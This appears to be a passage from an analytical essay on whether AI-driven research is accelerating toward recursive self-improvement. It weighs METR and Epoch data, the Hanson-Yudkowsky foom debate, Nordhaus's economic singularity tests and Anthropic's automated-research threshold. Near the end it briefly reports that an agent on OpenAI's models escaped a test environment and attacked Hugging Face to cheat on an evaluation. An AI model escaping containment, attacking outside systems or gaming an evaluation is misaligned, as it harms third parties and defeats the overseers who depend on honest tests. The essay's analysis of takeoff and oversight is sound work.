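METR's November tests also included some tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was unsurprised by the results, but thought researchers needed to do much more work of this kind.

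Epoch's and METR's staff were judging work like their own, so the grades may partly reflect their organizations' conventions. But their results fit the way developers train models, which is by rewarding correct answers. This is easy in programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answer. Rewarding a good choice of research question is much harder, since it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI ability and found it in three, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

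Anthropic has two replies. One is that models may acquire judgement as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny. The next-step test gives this some support, though only for small decisions within an investigation.

The other reply is that great insight is rarely needed. Big ideas come years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, work that Claude does well. Anthropic thinks setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work, so progress could speed up a lot even if people always had to do it. That is true, but a fixed human share would be a bottleneck of the kind described earlier, and at 5 percent it would limit the speedup to twentyfold.

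### Why a doubled pace is not yet a runaway

In a runaway, progress keeps accelerating because each improvement helps produce the next. Suppose a developer's software used to double in efficiency every 12 months, and AI has cut that to six. AI may act like any other good tool, so that every later doubling also takes six months, or each doubling may also make the AI a better researcher, so that the next takes 20 percent less time. The table shows the total time each process takes.

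| Doublings of efficiency | One-off speed-up | Speed-up that feeds the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 10.8 months |
| 3 | 18 months | 14.6 months |
| 5 | 30 months | 20.2 months |
| 10 | 60 months | 26.8 months |

The one-off speed-up keeps producing a doubling every six months for as long as the rest of the process allows. In the other process, infinitely many doublings would fit into 30 months, so the pattern would have to break down before then. But the two processes are identical after one doubling and only about five weeks apart after two. An observer who knew only that progress was twice as fast as before could not tell which process was under way.

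METR's estimate can't show whether progress is still accelerating, because it compares the average rate since October 2025 with the average rate before. Scores could have jumped once and then returned to their old rate of growth, settled into a steady but faster rate, or kept accelerating. Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. But a lasting change could mean either a steady faster rate or a rising one, and only a rising rate would be a sign of runaway progress.

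The acceleration also happened while developers were getting more chips. Kwa says that computing power is tripling every year, which under Greenblatt's rule would raise effective research by about 60 percent a year even if researchers got no faster. The returns parameter, r, describes what would happen on fixed hardware. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and no company has tested them by holding its hardware fixed.

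Finally, AI development still needs people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although some researchers saw "signs of life". At Anthropic, Claude's output made human code review the bottleneck, so the company had Claude review every proposed change too. It estimates that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Bottlenecks can be eased, but each one takes time to find and fix, and Anthropic's staff say they already have far more ideas than they can pursue.

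### Forecasts

Several forecasters have extended these trends and arrived at near-term dates for automated AI research. Benjamin Todd, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of the year. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that there is no clear bottleneck. He also regrets that Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, which leaves outsiders with little evidence either way about them.

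The companies are a little more cautious. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still working under human supervision, by March 2028. Anthropic expects that in 2027 models will manage tasks that take a person weeks. It thinks the most likely outcome is that AI does most of the development work while people set directions and judge results. It considers a stall unlikely because none of its measures has begun to level off.

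Some recent forecasts have been too low. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours, and in March Cotra called her prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the best public models had reached 27 hours by November, so her original prediction now looks fairly accurate, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. The 12-hour estimate was a poor basis for a large revision because its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

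In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Mathematics requires insight, and it shows how fast a field can change once models are good enough. But its answers are also the easiest to check of any field, and the evidence from Epoch and METR suggests that AI research is only partly like that.

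Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who estimated r for computer chess, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is a high chance within about two years for someone on the sceptical side of the debate. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The chess estimate was 0.83, slightly too low for a runaway on fixed hardware. If AI research is similar, progress would depend on building more chips and power stations, which takes much longer than writing better software.

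## Would the crossing be sudden, and how would anyone know?

Patel's and Erdil's forecasts are about ten years apart, but both assume that AI able to replace human experts will arrive at a particular time. Others doubt that there is any threshold to cross. Machines have helped people make better machines for centuries, and the doubters expect this to continue without a moment that anyone could date.

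### One project or the whole economy?

Hanson and Yudkowsky had the best-known dispute about this on a blog in late 2008, and published it as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought this could happen inside a single project, which would then outpace the rest of the world. Hanson thought any acceleration would be spread across the economy.

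Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It keeps the improved tools to itself and uses them to make still better ones, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. His team developed a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, email and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up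 among a large community of builders and users. If AI is like that, a project working alone won't get far ahead.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better software helped the team but left their brains unchanged, whereas an AI that rewrote itself would improve the inventor. He put most weight on how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of work and how much each success helps with the next. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

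Yudkowsky also argued that a gradual takeoff would need a coincidence, because progress looks steady only if each improvement leads to another of about the same size for many rounds. He saw no reason to expect this.

Whole economies do seem to grow steadily, though. American income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century, even as electricity, cars and computers each helped people invent other things. One likely reason is that societies put more people into research as ideas get harder to find. A single AI project might have nothing similar to keep its progress steady, so the example weakens Yudkowsky's argument without refuting it.

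A sceptic about foom, such as Hanson, can still expect an extremely fast transition. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter quotes Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. The doubling time fell by a factor of about 280 and then by about 60. Another fall of that size would bring it down to roughly three weeks to three months, though two earlier jumps are very little to extrapolate from.

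Hanson expected competitors to stay closer together when information leaks between them, when they share standards, and when they buy from one another. He thought leaks were the main reason the first adopters of farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage than the earliest forms of life had.

But leaks would keep rivals close to the leader only if they sped up along with everything else. Suppose the second-best developer is always three months behind the best. If ability doubles every year, the leader is only 19 percent ahead. If ability doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable.

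Hanson wrote that he couldn't recall a small team ever gaining sudden power from tools that rapidly improved one another. If an AI developer pulled years ahead of its rivals within a few months, using methods they couldn't copy, that would be strong evidence against his view. Yudkowsky's view would be hard to defend if AI systems did all of their own research for several years and the leading projects stayed roughly level.

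In 2026 the evidence is mixed. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI score about the same on Epoch AI's index, and each company needs a large staff and computing budget. Both facts fit Hanson's picture. But Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence from its rivals, as UberTool would. Yudkowsky could also reply that the situation he described hasn't arrived, because people are still part of the loop. That is fair, but it means his prediction can't be tested until they no longer are.

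### Tools that make tools

Toolmakers long ago built lathes and milling machines that could cut the parts for more precise ones. These machines soon made parts more precise than anything a person could make by hand. Precision kept improving without an explosion, within physical limits.

Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argues that AI will follow the same pattern. The newest tools have always helped build the next ones, and computers were doing superhuman calculations for their designers decades ago. He quotes Naam's example of Intel, whose engineers use its faster chips to run better design software, which helps them design even faster chips. But Intel's growth slowed as the company got bigger.

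But Intel's loop always included people. The economist William Nordhaus (2017) uses airline pilots to illustrate why this matters in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*. Reducing a plane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while going from one to none makes it infinite. A long history of machines helping people is therefore poor evidence about what happens when no people are left in the loop.

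Vinding argues that even with a million times as many agents writing software, chip production and energy would soon hold them back, so the question is whether the whole economy can grow explosively. In a separate essay, he says that most engines and power stations already reach 15 to 40 percent of their maximum efficiency, so their efficiency can double at most two or three more times.

This limit applies to engines but not to computers. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the 1940s. Vinding's point about chips and energy is stronger, but he goes too far in equating an intelligence explosion with an economic one, because software could improve enormously before factories did. He bases his scepticism partly on slow economic growth, so a lasting rise in the growth rate would be evidence against his view. So would a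 developer whose progress kept accelerating for years on the same chips.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, Altman expects superintelligence, as the gradualists' opponents do, and calls the use of AI tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". But he sounds like the gradualists when he describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He thinks people will get used to each new ability as it arrives.

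A smooth curve doesn't rule out a runaway, because a hyperbola is smooth too. Altman says that if AI could do a decade's research in a year or a month, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". In his essay, he predicts how the change will feel and says much less about its mathematical shape, so a jump that people could not absorb, with more change in a few weeks than in the previous few years, would count against him.

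### The view from inside

How the crossing feels to people living through it may be a bad guide to what is happening. Hutter imagines a virtual world of simulated people and supposes that its owners keep adding computing power. If they use it to speed up everything in that world equally, the inhabitants can't tell, because their clocks and everything else around them speed up as much as their thoughts do.

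For minds running at a thousand times normal speed, a day takes 86 seconds of our time. Their own world would seem normal to them, and they would notice the speedup only if they could see ours, where each second would seem to last about 17 minutes. If their speed grew hyperbolically, they would live through an endless future in a finite stretch of our time and see our world slow toward a stop.

Outsiders would notice the speed-up at first. They could record events and play them back slowly, but an hour's recording would take about six weeks to watch, and the backlog would keep growing. Eventually their equipment would be too slow to record anything useful. The signals might not look intelligent either, because a message compressed as far as possible is indistinguishable from random noise. Hutter concludes that both groups could miss an intelligence explosion, the inhabitants because nothing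 changes for them and the outsiders because they can no longer follow it.

Hutter doesn't think extra computing power has to produce more intelligence. Owners who used it to add inhabitants would get a larger society of equally clever individuals. The society might be cleverer as a whole, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but he sees no clear link between how many people make a decision and how good it is.

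He calls these scenarios caricatures, and AI research in 2026 looks quite different from them. An artificial researcher that thinks a thousand times faster would still have to wait for experiments to run on real chips. In Hutter's terms, the agent is faster but its environment is not, so its decisions become better reasoned but less informed. The researcher would notice the change because every experiment would seem extremely slow. People outside could also measure its output, as long as it worked on their problems.

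Hutter's argument is still a good reason to distrust impressions, and public announcements are no more reliable. Altman wrote in 2025 that humanity was already "past the event horizon". In July 2026 he said it was in the singularity, and in December he said it was on the eve of the singularity. The eve should come first, so he was presumably not applying a fixed test.

*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Elon Musk agrees with Altman's July remark and that Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, does not. Days earlier, an agent running on OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Jackson said that the agent was still pursuing a task people had set and that OpenAI could still shut it down. He thinks a singularity would require AI that sets its own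 goals and can sustain itself. Neither Good's argument nor Vinge's requires this independence.

### Would the economy show it?

Nordhaus places the singularity at economic growth above 20 percent a year, a threshold that is easier to measure. At that rate the economy would double in under four years. Better computers don't guarantee such growth, because information can't replace food and most production also needs labour, energy and materials.

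The outcome in his model depends on how easily "information capital", meaning computers and software, can replace labour. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, labour limits growth, and further improvements in computing eventually have little effect. If it is above 1, computers do more and more of the work and help to produce more computers, so growth keeps accelerating. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and computers improving by 10 percent a year, growth exceeds the range of the graph after about 70 years. Wages also rise steeply, even though workers' share of income falls towards zero.

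*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, points out that growth in this model accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes. So Nordhaus's singularity doesn't need a machine that designs better machines, and either his singularity or Good's could happen without the other.

In the published version of the paper, Nordhaus (2021) again concluded that the singularity was not near. The table lists his six tests, their results in the 2017 version, and any recent American evidence.

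| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result in 2017 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, close to 1 | No reliable current estimate |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Output per hour up 2.1% in a year |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but about a century away | Pay and benefits down to 49.6% of income |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Economists disagree about which direction to expect |
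| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Positive, but over a century away | Still rising |
| Uncounted gains from computing raise productivity in other industries | Negative | No regular measurements |

The last test addresses an objection from Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who said that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus reasoned that if businesses were getting much better computing than the statistics record, productivity would appear to surge in the industries that use it, but he found no broad surge.

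The 2026 productivity figure, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), is at the low end of the range for the past two years. The whole economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). That is fast for the United States but far below 20 percent.

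The fall in labour's share of income looks more dramatic. The International Business Times, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026), reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which pay and benefits make up less than half of national income. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share passes 80 percent, and he found that capital's share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would take another 63 years to reach 80 percent, even if everything except pay and benefits counts as capital income.

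AI investment is the hardest of these figures to interpret. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the money goes on imports. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The spending raises information capital's share of all capital, as Nordhaus's fifth test requires, but it would do so even if the investors were wrong about AI.

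The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026 it rated six of its twelve indicators neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both shares began rising long before today's AI, so their continued rise is a weak sign of an AI takeoff, although the lab's method counts the persistence of a trend since 2010 as evidence.

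The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output, but if AI made each machine far more productive, output might grow faster instead. Interest rates are the most forward-looking of the indicators. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders can demand higher rates before any boom arrives. The lab considers the current evidence from interest rates mild.

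Nordhaus hoped that his tests would give early warning. But his estimates of a century or so come from extending recent trends in a straight line, and in a singularity the trends would not stay straight. The tests are good evidence that the American economy has not yet changed in the way he describes, but much weaker evidence about the next ten years.

### A threshold in a company's rules

A developer can look for acceleration closer to its source, in AI research itself. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that automates research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that one of the two ways the company can meet it is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to this.

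The other concerns the pace of progress across models. Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. This is harder than doubling the productivity of its researchers, because they still have to wait for chips. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

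On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told American regulators, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had said that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about where the company's research is heading.

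Expectations count because the company's measurements lag behind events. Test scores show a faster pace only after researchers have done the work and trained the models. Suppose the delay is six months. If the pace has doubled, the company will by then have made a year's worth of ordinary progress, and if it has risen tenfold, five years' worth. In a version of the filing from 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. METR's figure of 1.97, calculated from the company's August data, also suggests that the observed pace was so close to a doubling that even a modest forecast would have pushed it past that threshold.

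However, outsiders can't check an expectation. The filing does not name the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts but couldn't pass them on because Anthropic redacted them. The statement also appeared in a document for investors, who may welcome faster progress, although companies have to disclose risks in such filings.

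Anthropic's policy does not require the company to stop when the threshold is met. It calls for Anthropic to record its critical development work and use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Anthropic also plans more security research, systematic tests of whether its models have the intended aims, and risk reports with outside review. It recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

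### What the tests can miss

The first route in Anthropic's policy comes closest to testing for a threshold of ability. But a model could design better AI than any of the company's researchers and still fail this test because it cost more than they did, even though Good's argument would already apply to it. Such a model could also fail because it still needed a few people for some task.

The second route is closer to a test of feedback, since it involves judging whether acceleration is likely to lead to more acceleration. It could miss a slow runaway, in which the pace is only 20 percent above normal but keeps rising. It could also give a false alarm if the pace doubled once and the forecasters wrongly expected it to double again.

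Economic statistics would probably show a feedback loop very late. If AI research made up half a percent of the economy and its output doubled, GDP would rise by half a percent, which would be hard to tell from an ordinary good year. The loop could run for some time inside a few companies before its products changed anything Nordhaus measures. Some of Vinge's signs, such as machines taking over higher-level jobs, might appear sooner, but ordinary automation can produce those too.

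None of these tests measures whether people can still predict events. Researchers could measure that by recording forecasts a year ahead and checking whether the errors keep growing. They would have to choose the questions carefully, because forecasters might still predict test scores quite well while failing to foresee what AI systems would do, such as attacking another company to cheat on an evaluation.

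Anthropic's early warning has the same weakness, because it depends on forecasts. If forecasting fails as AI improves, the company will have only the lagging measurements when a delay would do the most harm.
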